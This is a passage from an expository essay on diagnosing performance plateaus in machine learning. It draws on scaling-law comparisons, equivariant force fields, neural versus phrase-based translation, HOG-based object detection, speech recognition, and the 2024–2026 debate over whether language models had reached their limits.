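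The same distinction applies to compute. Suppose an old method has an error of a_old·C^(−b_old) above the floor after training with compute C, and a new method follows the same formula with a_new and b_new. The new method reaches the old one's error with less compute, by a factor of

saving(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/b_new) · C^(1 − b_old/b_new).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the saving is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the saving grows with compute.

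### Which gains in language modelling grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured these savings for language models. They compared modern transformers with older transformers and with an LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The older transformers lacked four later improvements, including newer ways of encoding word positions and of keeping the network's internal values in a stable range.

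An ablation at one small scale would have missed most of the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because that advantage grows with compute. The scaling exponent for compute was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's compute requirement to the modern transformer's by about 1.9, but multiplies the same ratio for the older transformer by only about 1.1. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to come within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5.

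Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total compute saving of 3,360 times relative to the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this came from the switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data, two changes whose benefit grows with compute. The total is very uncertain because their largest models had only about 29 million parameters. When they made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two changes still accounted for most of the progress.

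*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had instead concluded from historical results that changes in scaling exponents contributed little. Gundlach and colleagues point out that compute budgets grew about fourfold a year, so a single invention whose benefit grows with compute could look like a steady stream of new inventions. These explanations are hard to tell apart in historical data. Controlled experiments separate them better, but so far only at small scale.

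They may also have counted too many gains as constant. They assumed that mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, always save a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 and 20 times, both from studies in which the saving grows with compute. It also describes a study in which filtering the training data helped at small budgets but hurt at large ones.

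### A representation that steepened the curve

A cleaner ablation of a representation comes from chemistry. When a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Many earlier networks described each atom only with numbers that stay the same under rotation. *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP, a network that also describes each atom with vectors and more complex geometric objects that rotate with the molecule. A network whose features transform this way is called equivariant.

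The researchers trained the equivariant network and a version restricted to plain numbers on 10 to 1,000 arrangements of water molecules. The equivariant version was more accurate at every training-set size, and its learning curve was steeper. This surprised the researchers, because better methods had usually lowered the curve without changing its slope. Adding more complex objects to the vectors lowered the error again but did not steepen the curve further. The results were similar when the researchers controlled for the number of weights and features.

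On a separate dataset for water and ice, NequIP trained on 133 structures predicted forces better than an earlier network trained on 133,500, although NequIP's energy predictions were worse. A better representation could have saved a team using the earlier network most of the work of collecting more data, even though the stall would have looked like a data shortage.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) repeated the comparison with up to 34 million training examples and found that the advantage of equivariant networks widened with compute. Using more complex geometric objects also improved the exponent, unlike in NequIP, though Ngo and Ravanbakhsh scaled compute, whereas Batzner and colleagues scaled data. Their main comparison is also less controlled, because the networks differed in more than their treatment of symmetry. They cite work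 by Brehmer and colleagues in which ordinary networks trained on rotated copies of the data caught up, given enough compute, so it remains unclear whether built-in symmetry is always better at scale.

### When the small test picks the loser

Comparing methods on too little data can mislead a team, as an example from machine translation shows. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained a neural network and an older phrase-based system to translate English into Spanish. The phrase-based system pieces together translations of short phrases from its training data. They scored both systems by BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches a human translation.

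| English words in the training data | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural and phrase-based curves crossed at about 15 million words. From the smallest dataset to the largest, each doubling added an average of 3.0 points to the neural score but only 1.2 to the phrase-based score. Adding a language model trained on two billion words raised the best phrase-based score to 30.4, still below the neural network's.

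With the smallest training set, the neural system wrote fluent Spanish unrelated to the English. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. A team with a million words of training data might reasonably have concluded that the approach didn't work.

But the crossing point also depended on tuning. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that earlier comparisons had trained neural networks on small datasets with settings meant for large ones. With 100,000 words of German–English data, their untuned network scored 0.00 and the phrase-based system scored 15.87. After they modernised the network and adapted it to small data, the network scored 16.57, and it also beat the phrase-based system at every larger size they tested, up to 3.2 million words.

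The most effective adaptations were shrinking the vocabulary, which added 4.9 points, and randomly dropping more words and internal values during training, which added about 3.5. The margin at 100,000 words was small, and the languages were different and the networks newer than in the 2017 study. Even so, the crossing at 15 million words was not a fixed property of neural translation.

### What these experiments can miss

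Ablations and substitutions that change one part at a time can be misleading when parts interact. If two spam checks each catch nearly all spam, removing one barely changes the results, so each looks useless until the team removes both. Substitution can understate how much a stage matters when another stage also limits accuracy. Two stages that each succeed 10% of the time give 1% accuracy if their failures are independent. Perfecting one raises accuracy to only 10%, but perfecting both raises it to 100%. A team that suspects either problem has to change parts in pairs.

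The value of a part can also depend on what else is in the system. Sennrich and Zhang gained 0.6 points at 100,000 words by adding a component for translating individual words, but adding it to their fully tuned system lowered the score by 0.5. Gundlach and colleagues found that all their improvements together saved a factor of 7.9 at small scale, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. In leave-one-out tests in reinforcement learning, choices that had helped a weak recipe hardly changed the ceiling of a strong one.

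Unequal tuning is harder to correct. A baseline may have been tuned for years and a new method for only weeks, so a comparison that looks fair can mostly reflect the difference in tuning. The bias can also favour the new method when the scale changes. Gundlach and colleagues found little research on how to scale LSTMs, and the regularisation recommended for small datasets raised their LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. They tuned learning rates the same way for every architecture, but acknowledge that a fuller search might narrow the gap. Teams should give each method a similar tuning budget at every scale and check whether the ranking still changes as the budget grows.

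Most ablations also leave the basic form of the problem unchanged. For example, a speech recogniser might convert audio into phonemes, the basic sounds linguists use to describe speech, and then convert the phonemes into words. A team could improve every part of the phoneme recogniser and still pass only phonemes to the next stage. Ng points out that phonemes describe speech imperfectly and so can limit the whole system. A network that goes directly from audio to text avoids this limit but may do worse on a small dataset because it lacks the linguists' knowledge, so the team would have to compare the two systems at several data sizes.

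In the person-detector study, people who looked at whole photographs in colour or grey did better than any combination of human and machine stages. Parikh and Zitnick took this as a sign that people may not use the detector's pipeline at all. Similarly, in language modelling, Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work in which many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit. The large gain came from replacing the whole architecture, and ablating the LSTM's parts could not have revealed this.

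## How plateaus in object detection and speech recognition were diagnosed and ended

Researchers diagnosed the plateaus in object detection and speech recognition before they knew what would end them. Their methods included learning curves, substitutions and comparisons with people. Deep neural networks then brought large gains in both fields, so we can check how much each diagnosis had predicted.

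### Detectors built from edge directions

An object detector has to find every object of a given category in a photograph and draw a box around each one. Around 2010, most leading detectors described images with histograms of oriented gradients, or HOG. HOG divides part of an image into small square cells and measures how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. It discards the exact position of an edge within its cell and the overall brightness, so a chair gets much the same description in bright and dim light.

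The simplest detector multiplies each of these counts by a learned weight and adds up the results. The set of weights is called a template. One template can't match a bus seen from both the front and the side, so a detector can hold several and use the highest score:

S = max over m of (w_m · φ + b_m)

Here φ is the list of HOG counts, w_m holds the weights of template m, and b_m is a constant for that template.

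A deformable part model uses smaller templates for the parts of an object. The parts can shift relative to one another, but the score drops as they move away from their usual positions. The detector searches for the arrangement with the highest total score.

### Ten times the training data

The best scores on the PASCAL benchmark rose between 2006 and 2011, but the training sets also grew, so the improvement might have come from better methods or just from more data. To find out, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues collected about ten times as many training images for 11 of the 20 PASCAL categories, which raised the number of labelled objects from 6,167 to 81,075 (*Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?*, 2012). They published a longer version, *Do We Need More Training Data?*, in 2015.

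At first, more data sometimes made the detectors worse. The training method, a support vector machine, minimises

½‖w‖² + C · (sum of the penalties on the training examples).

The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much the errors count relative to that term. Doubling the number of examples of the object roughly doubles their contribution to the penalties, so a fixed C regularises the model less as the dataset grows. When the researchers re-tuned C for each dataset size, a single face template improved with more data. They suspected that other detectors had the same problem, since most used one value of C for every category.

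Mixing training data could also hurt performance. A template trained only on frontal faces beat one trained on faces from all angles, despite seeing fewer examples. The all-angles template had a lower training loss (1.29 against 3.48) but made more classification errors on the training images (900 against 470). A few very difficult examples can add enough to the loss to distort the whole template, although each counts as only one error.

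With both problems under control, performance still levelled off at around ten templates and 100 examples per template. In 2012 the researchers plotted the scores for all 11 categories on a linear axis and reported that they had saturated. In the longer version of the paper they also used a logarithmic axis, on which the same scores rose in roughly straight lines, and they described this as diminishing returns rather than true saturation. Even on the steepest line, for motorbikes, reaching an average precision of 95% would take about 10¹² examples, over a hundred million times as many as they had collected. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates so far beyond the data.

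On faces, rigid templates using HOG features peaked at 76% with 900 training examples. A part model using the same features reached 91% with fewer than 200, so the features could not be what held the templates at 76%. By extrapolation, the templates would have needed about 10¹⁰ faces to match the part model, a gain of only about two points for each tenfold increase in data.

Zhu and colleagues explained the difference by showing that a part model is equivalent to about 10²⁰ rigid templates, one for each arrangement of the parts. These templates share the weights of their parts, so the model can recognise arrangements it has never seen. To separate the effect of sharing parts from the effect of allowing new arrangements, they built a model that shared parts but allowed only the arrangements in its training images. It scored 85% on faces, so sharing accounted for about nine of the 15 points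 and new arrangements for about six.

The 91% model was also trained on images in which people had marked the eyes, mouth and other landmarks. A standard part model without these labels reached only 79%. On buses, where no model had landmark labels, parts raised the score from 56% to 63%. So the experiment shows that HOG did not cause the templates' plateau, but better structure alone brought a smaller gain than the gap between 76% and 91% suggests. Part models also levelled off on the amounts of data then available.

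### What people could see in the features

*HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) tested the features more directly by turning HOG descriptions back into pictures. The method learned two matching dictionaries of about a thousand entries each, U for image patches and V for their HOG descriptions. Given a description y, it found a small set of coefficients α for which Vα was close to y, and computed the picture as Uα.

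The reconstructed images made some strange errors understandable. A part model had confidently detected a car in a patch of sea, and the reconstruction of that patch did look like a car. The patch's features were nearly the same as those of a car. The researchers concluded that a better learning algorithm or more data would probably not remove such errors, and that "the features are to blame".

They then tested people in place of the detector. For each category, they took about 5,000 image windows that the part model had scored highly, about 20% of which contained the object. Twenty-five people judged whether each window contained the object, seeing only its HOG reconstruction, and their average vote served as the window's score. For chairs, the researchers repeated the test with the original photographs. The table gives the average precision.

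| Category | People shown reconstructions | Part model | People shown photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Cat | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.87 | – |
| Person | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |

Vondrick and colleagues treated people as an ideal learning algorithm and inferred that the part model was probably close to the limit of HOG. The results for cars and people weaken this argument. The detector beat the human score by ten points on people, which would be impossible if that score were a limit. The researchers suggested that humans tend to see people in abstract pictures. That may be right, but it would mean that humans are not an ideal learner for this task.

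The reconstructions also lost some of the information in the HOG descriptions. A much slower method, which ran for days on one image, recovered finer detail from the same description. In a separate test with 20 categories, people correctly named the object in only 38% of the reconstructions, compared with 5% for guessing. The human scores are therefore a lower bound on the performance HOG allows, since a better reconstruction or a better learner might have extracted more from it.

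### Two verdicts on the same features

Carl Vondrick worked on both studies. Their conclusions about HOG seem to conflict but can both be true, because the researchers changed different things. Zhu and colleagues found that HOG did not cause the ceiling on rigid templates. Their face experiment kept the features and improved the structure built on them. *HOGgles* identified HOG as the cause of errors that part models kept making. Its chair experiment compared people who saw the features with people who saw the full photograph.

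The chair scores support both diagnoses. People shown reconstructions beat the part model by 12 points, so a better method could have got more out of HOG. People shown photographs scored a further 33 points higher. Most of the gap between the part model and people shown photographs therefore came from information lost in HOG or in the reconstruction, and the experiment can't separate those two losses.

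The studies also point to different remedies. Missing structure causes approximation error, which a team can reduce without new features. Information that HOG discards adds irreducible error for every model that receives only HOG, however good its structure. Members of a team in 2013 could have accepted both findings and still disagreed about which problem to work on first.

### Learned features

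Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, describe progress on PASCAL between 2010 and 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems and from minor variants of successful methods. They ended the plateau with R-CNN, which picks out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object and stretches each to a fixed size. A convolutional network, which applies layers of learned filters, turns each region into 4,096 numbers, and a linear classifier for each category uses those numbers to score the region. The researchers first trained the network to classify 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, then trained it further on PASCAL.

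On the 2010 version of PASCAL, R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 53.7%, compared with 33.4% for the part model and 40.4% for the best earlier system. On the 2007 version, it scored 54.2% without the step that corrects the position of its boxes, compared with 33.7% for the part model. The choice of regions doesn't explain the gain. An earlier detector that picked regions the same way but used hand-designed features scored 35.1% on the 2010 version, while R-CNN without box correction scored 50.2%.

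The size of the network doesn't explain it either. When Girshick and colleagues used only the convolutional layers, which hold 6% of the parameters, and skipped the extra training on PASCAL, the system still scored 44.2% on the 2007 version.

R-CNN was trained on far more labelled photographs than the part model, which could explain some of its lead. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) found that a large convolutional network could learn from a modest amount of data without ImageNet, but that training on ImageNet first improved it significantly. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) later showed that detectors trained without ImageNet could often match those trained with it. The extra photographs were therefore very useful in 2013, but the new representation did not permanently depend on them.

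The clearest test of the learned features was to put them into the old system. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* (Girshick, Iandola and colleagues, 2014) kept the part model and replaced HOG with learned features. The resulting detector significantly outperformed part models based on HOG and slightly outperformed a comparable version of R-CNN. This is much stronger evidence for the conclusion of *HOGgles* than R-CNN's score, because R-CNN changed the whole system.

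### How much the diagnoses had predicted

Zhu and colleagues were right in 2012 that collecting more of the same data would bring little benefit. They also saw significant room for improvement without new features, and there was some. The best system before R-CNN, which combined part models with image segmentation and context, beat the plain part model by seven points on the 2010 version of the benchmark. But R-CNN's gain over the plain part model was nearly three times as large. In the 2015 version of their paper, they expected the greatest gains to come from representations and learning algorithms that use large datasets efficiently. R-CNN fits that description well, but it was already known by then.

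Vondrick and colleagues came closer by forecasting, at almost the same time as R-CNN was published, substantial improvements from features that captured finer detail and higher-level information. Their description of persistent false alarms also fits R-CNN's results. Compared with the part model, a larger share of R-CNN's errors came from badly placed boxes and a smaller share from mistaking background or other objects for the target.

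They had evidence besides HOG for their prediction, though. A convolutional network had won the ImageNet classification contest in 2012, and researchers at that year's workshop argued about whether the result would carry over to detection. Parikh and Zitnick had identified features as the main weakness in 2010, two years before that result, through experiments with human subjects.

The forecast also left out how to build better features. Two earlier teams had added learned features to part models, one using common contour shapes and the other a dictionary of small image patches. They gained only 2.5 and 4 points over their own HOG baselines. A team that had correctly blamed the features could have tried either method and concluded that the diagnosis was wrong.

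*HOGgles* was less successful at predicting which categories would improve. These are the scores on the 2007 version of PASCAL:

| Category | Part model | R-CNN | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 20.0% | 32.7% | 12.7 |
| Cat | 23.0% | 60.7% | 37.7 |
| Car | 58.2% | 71.0% | 12.8 |
| Person | 43.2% | 54.2% | 11.0 |
| All 20 categories | 33.7% | 54.2% | 20.5 |

The human experiment suggested that detectors had already used nearly all the useful information in HOG for cars, but that much remained unused for cats. If so, new features should have helped most with cars, but R-CNN's gain on cats was about three times as large. This doesn't conclusively refute the suggestion, because R-CNN also changed how the detector learned, which may have helped with cats. Chairs give a simpler reason for caution, because the new features recovered only a small part of the information that let people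 score 0.96 when they saw the photographs.

### Conversational speech before deep networks

Speech recognition stayed with one kind of model, the hidden Markov model, for much longer. An acoustic model estimates how well each frame of sound fits each state of the hidden Markov model, and a language model then favours likely sequences of words. For decades the acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture, which describes each state's frames as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions.

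These systems improved quickly on some tasks. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the error rate on spoken queries to a naval database fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years. Telephone conversations were much harder. A recogniser that was among the best on newspaper text read aloud initially got about 67% of words wrong on Switchboard, a collection of such conversations. More training data and better modelling had lowered that rate to 43% by 1996, while human transcribers got about 4% of words wrong.

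Part of the difficulty was the way people talk in spontaneous conversation. In one experiment, speakers held such conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. The recogniser's error rate was 52.6% on the conversations and 28.8% on the readings.

Lippmann also looked for the part of the recogniser that was furthest behind people, by removing the help that context gives. When a recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary had to treat every word as equally likely, its error rate was 17%. People who heard nonsense sentences built from a similar number of words had an error rate of only 2%. The materials weren't identical, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The language model had masked the weakness of the acoustic model, and Lippmann recommended basic research on acoustic modelling.

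Fifteen years later, Chin-Hui Lee made a similar diagnosis. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment in which Lee and I-Fan Chen varied the language model in one recogniser and kept the acoustic model fixed. The error rate was 5.1% with a language model that used the two preceding words and 69.2% with no language model. Lee took this as a sign that the field had neglected important lines of research on the way to its success. According to an update to the post, the experiment was not an ideal way to compare machines with people, partly because recognisers give the language model an artificially high weight.

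### Bourlard's case for higher error rates

If the acoustic model was the weak part, the obvious course was to try other kinds. *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, 1995) argued that the field discouraged this by expecting new ideas to lower the error rate immediately. Researchers had tuned the leading approach for years and had reached a local minimum, where any small change made the system worse. Almost any sufficiently new approach would therefore raise the error rate at first, and researchers who pursued only immediate improvements would reject the new approaches that the remaining problems probably required.

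Suppose years of tuning have cut the old method's error rate from 50% to 40%. A new method starts at 45% and would reach 35% after the same tuning. It is better at every stage of development, but a team that compares today's systems sees 45% against 40% and drops the new one.

Bourlard gave examples in which researchers had improved recognition by first accepting more errors, in one case an error rate of 130%. (The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.) But most ideas that raise the error rate are simply worse, so a team could use this argument to excuse any failure unless it also says what progress it expects and by when. One partial solution is to combine a new component with the old system, because a component that performs worse on its own can still improve the combination. In *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, Morgan, Ellis and colleagues combined a new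 kind of sound feature with conventional models when transcribing broadcast news.

Bourlard was one of the main advocates of neural networks for speech, so he had an interest in the question. In *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard and Morgan describe how fairly simple networks could replace Gaussian mixtures in supplying the probabilities that a hidden Markov model needs. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) enlarged such networks and their training sets together. The networks had one hidden layer and distinguished 54 kinds of speech sound. Errors kept falling, but the largest systems brought diminishing returns.

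### What deep networks changed

Deep networks replaced Gaussian mixtures within a few years. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) summarises the results of four research groups. On one Switchboard test, a deep network trained on 309 hours of speech had an error rate of 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for a highly tuned Gaussian-mixture system trained on the same data.

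The table shows the steps between these results. Apart from the last row, all the systems learned from the same 309 hours.

| Acoustic model | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 45.1 | 19.6% |
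| The same, with more accurate training labels | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| The same, with two-thirds of the weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours, adapted to each speaker | 102.4 | 18.6% |

The largest gain, 6.1 points, came from arranging the same number of parameters in seven layers instead of one. Using neighbouring frames added another 3.7 points. The smallest network in the table was also the most accurate, so the gains did not come from adding parameters.

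In the last row, Gaussian mixtures matched the deep network with more than six times the data, adaptation to each speaker and several passes over each recording. This complicates the idea that they had reached a limit. A team aiming for an 18.6% error rate faced a capacity plateau if it could get 2,000 hours of speech, but a wrong-representation plateau if it had only 309 hours.

Hinton and colleagues attribute the difference to efficiency. Gaussian mixtures can approximate any distribution with enough components, but they may need a very large number. For example, a suitable model needs only a few parameters to describe points close to the surface of a sphere, while a mixture needs many Gaussians to cover the surface. Speech may have a similarly simple structure, because a speaker produces it by moving a few parts of the vocal tract.

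The gains varied a lot between tasks. The error rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5% on broadcast news, where both systems learned from 50 hours of speech, and from 52.3% to 47.6% on YouTube videos. Switchboard, the example people usually cite, showed the largest relative improvement of the five tasks in the review.

### What the new systems kept

The new systems kept much of the old ones, including hidden Markov models, language models and thousands of states that depended on the neighbouring sounds. Even their training labels came from an older recogniser, which used Gaussian mixtures to work out which state each frame belonged to. When this recogniser was more accurate, so was the network trained on its labels. A team that had thrown out the old system would have lost its source of labels.

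Some of the old system's parts suited only Gaussian mixtures. Engineers had compressed the sound into roughly independent features because mixtures handle correlated features badly. Deep networks don't have this problem, and on a small benchmark their error rate was 1.7 percentage points lower with a less processed version of the sound. A team that switched to a deep network but left everything else unchanged would have underestimated it.

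The outcome also partly supports the simulation tests that had traced many recognition errors to the false assumption that successive frames are independent. Hinton and colleagues attribute most of the gain to using neighbouring frames and predicting detailed, context-dependent states. The networks reduced the errors caused by the independence assumption but did not remove it, because the hidden Markov model still combined the frame scores as if they were independent.

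Many researchers at first credited the networks' success to pretraining, in which each layer learned to model the sound without labels. On Switchboard, however, pretraining lowered the error rate by less than one point. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) concludes that the modern networks were quite similar to much older ones, but were trained with more computing power, more data and better optimisation.

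The results in the table suggest that the networks of the 1990s lacked depth as well as computing power. A network with one hidden layer and 43.6 million parameters did worse than Gaussian mixtures, and only slightly better than them when it was given neighbouring frames. Using more computing power to train a wider version of the old network would have gained little. Computing power helped mainly by making deep networks practical to train. Whether the earlier networks were on a capacity plateau therefore depends on whether "the approach" meant neural networks in general or networks with one hidden layer.

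This history gives Bourlard's argument mixed support. The single-layer network in the table is the kind of intermediate step that a team would drop if it insisted on lower error immediately. But deep networks didn't have to go through a long period of higher error. By about 2009 they were beating the best published results on a small benchmark, and the standard measure then helped them spread. The two decades before that were harder, because neural networks were useful mostly for supplying extra features to Gaussian mixtures.

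### Why remembered cases mislead

Both histories are well known because a better approach came along, so they are a poor guide to how often a new representation ends a plateau. Suppose that 100 approaches stall. New representations end 30 of the plateaus, more data or better tuning ends 50, and 20 never end. If people write histories of 24 cases from the first group, five from the second and one from the third, a new representation will have ended the plateau in 80% of the histories but in only 30% of all the cases.

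The same fields contain many cases that are rarely retold. The error rate on naval queries fell by more than four-fifths while researchers kept the same general type of model, and few people remember the 20% error rate as a plateau. Some new ideas also achieved little. The two kinds of learned features barely improved part models. Zhu and colleagues themselves invented a more flexible part model that could grow with the data, but found no significant improvement in detection.

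Hindsight also makes the right decision look available earlier than it was. Researchers used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s, before support vector machines displaced them. Someone who still argued for using convolutional networks in 2000 was right about the representation but had no collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs to train them on. A manager who rejected the idea then might have been reasonable.

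Forecasts published before the outcome avoid some of these problems. Lippmann's comparison pointed to the acoustic model 15 years before deep networks replaced it, and Parikh and Zitnick's pointed to visual features three years before R-CNN. Both compared people with machines after limiting the information available to one or both. That is some evidence for the method, but the same bias may apply here. Any similar comparisons that pointed to the wrong component would have attracted much less attention, and nobody seems to have counted them.

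## Whether language models had reached their limit, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, many people in AI believed that language models were improving more slowly than before, but they disagreed about the cause. People on both sides published forecasts at the time, so hindsight distorts this case less than the histories of vision and speech.

### The reports of late 2024

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. For years, companies had improved their models mainly by making this stage bigger. In Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, said that the gains from larger pretraining runs had plateaued. A Bloomberg report that NDTV republished that November said that OpenAI's new model, Orion, did poorly on coding questions it hadn't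 been trained on, and that OpenAI did not consider it as big an advance as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. The report also said that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

The reports were weak evidence about the cause. They contained no learning curves and relied on anonymous insiders who were comparing a few models with their own expectations. Under a power law, gains shrink unless each new model uses a much larger multiple of the resources.

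Training data was also running short. Two of Bloomberg's sources blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of coding data. In a conference talk that December, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, Sutskever predicted that pretraining "as we know it" would end because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". In a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, the data term stops shrinking when the supply of data stops growing, so the loss can't fall below a fixed level, however large the model. The reports fit this explanation, but they would also fit a kind of network that was close to the lowest loss it could reach even with more data.

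### The argument that the network was wrong

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was the best-known advocate of the second explanation. He argued that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about objects, causes and the effects of their actions, so a system that learns by predicting text can't acquire it. He proposed a system that learns from video and other sensory data, predicts the consequences of actions in an abstract representation, and plans by comparing those predictions.

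LeCun also argued that long answers must fail because errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability e of introducing an error that the model can't recover from, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, that probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

The argument about errors now looks weak, because models can notice and correct mistakes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 120 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Training doubled the average length of an answer, from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, but accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. The formula can still fit these averages if training cut e, the error rate per token, by nearly two-thirds. But if training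 can change e that much, the formula doesn't set a limit on the network.

The argument about missing knowledge is harder to dismiss. If text doesn't contain what a task requires, no model that receives only text can reduce the resulting error, whatever its architecture. But the argument leaves open which tasks these are, and LeCun and others had often underestimated how much a model could learn from text.

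Many researchers shared the doubts about scaling. In March 2025 the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, published a survey of 475 people. According to van der Weij, 76% of them thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at many intellectual tasks. The question covered all current approaches to AI, not only language models. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. According to The Decoder's summary, the accompanying panel's concerns included long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning.

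### The reply and the forecasts

Others thought the problem lay in data or training. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argued that pretraining was only one stage of development and that later stages were still bringing gains. It pointed to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which uses extra computation to reason before it answers. In Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely also distinguished a plateau in pretraining from a limit on deep learning as a whole, but doubted that long reasoning would be affordable.

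| Date | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Lovely: the next models will bring a much smaller jump than GPT-4 did | Matches the reports about Orion, though Lovely had already heard rumours from the companies |
| October 2024 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI: agents will feel like the next giant breakthrough | Largely borne out |
| November 2024 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: scaling will probably keep working | Models kept improving, but not through pretraining alone |
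| December 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining will end for lack of data | Unclear, because companies don't publish the necessary comparisons |
| January 2025 | LeCun: language models will lose their central place within about five years | Open until 2030, with little sign of it so far |
| March 2025 | Most AAAI respondents: scaling current approaches is unlikely to achieve general intelligence | Cannot be scored, because the forecast has no deadline |

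Benchmark scores rose sharply over the next two years. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of difficult reasoning questions from many disciplines, on which the best model scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools and the models in the 2025 paper could not, so better models alone don't account for the whole rise.

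*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a professional, and the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% on the same index for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next-best models in its comparison.

AI also began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Kruer (2026) wrote *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* in response to one such result, about the equations that describe fluid flow. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof unsettled many people in the AI industry.

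These results refute the claim that language models as a whole had reached their limit in 2024. They don't show that larger pretraining runs alone would have produced the same progress.

### More capacity or a changed approach

The systems of 2026 still generate text one token at a time with the same general kind of network. Companies added large-scale reinforcement learning, much longer reasoning, and tools such as web search and code execution. Whether these additions count as more capacity depends on what a team regards as its approach.

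| What the team holds fixed | Verdict on the 2024 stall |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on human-written text | A wrong-representation plateau, if the supply of useful text had really run out |
| The kind of network, with any training method and any length of reasoning | A capacity plateau, which more computation and more training data ended |
| The same network without tools | Probably a capacity plateau, but the highest scores don't show how much the tools contributed |

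Reinforcement learning eases a data shortage because the model writes its own attempts and a checker scores them. A company can produce more training examples by using more computation, as long as it has problems with checkable answers. A team can also use more computation after training, by letting the model reason longer before it answers. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told an audience in 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

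Earlier language models could already write out their intermediate steps, and models like o1 learned to do this for longer and more effectively. This is closer to making better use of an existing representation than to adopting a new one. Longer reasoning is arguably also a change of representation, because writing down intermediate steps lets a transformer get past the limit on what it can compute in a single pass.

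The second row of the table matters most for the dispute between LeCun and the advocates of scaling, because they disagreed about the kind of network. The network did not hold down scores on these benchmarks in 2024. But a company that had planned only for larger pretraining runs had to change its approach. Reinforcement learning may also reach its own limits, as the fitted ceilings on its training curves suggest.

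### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

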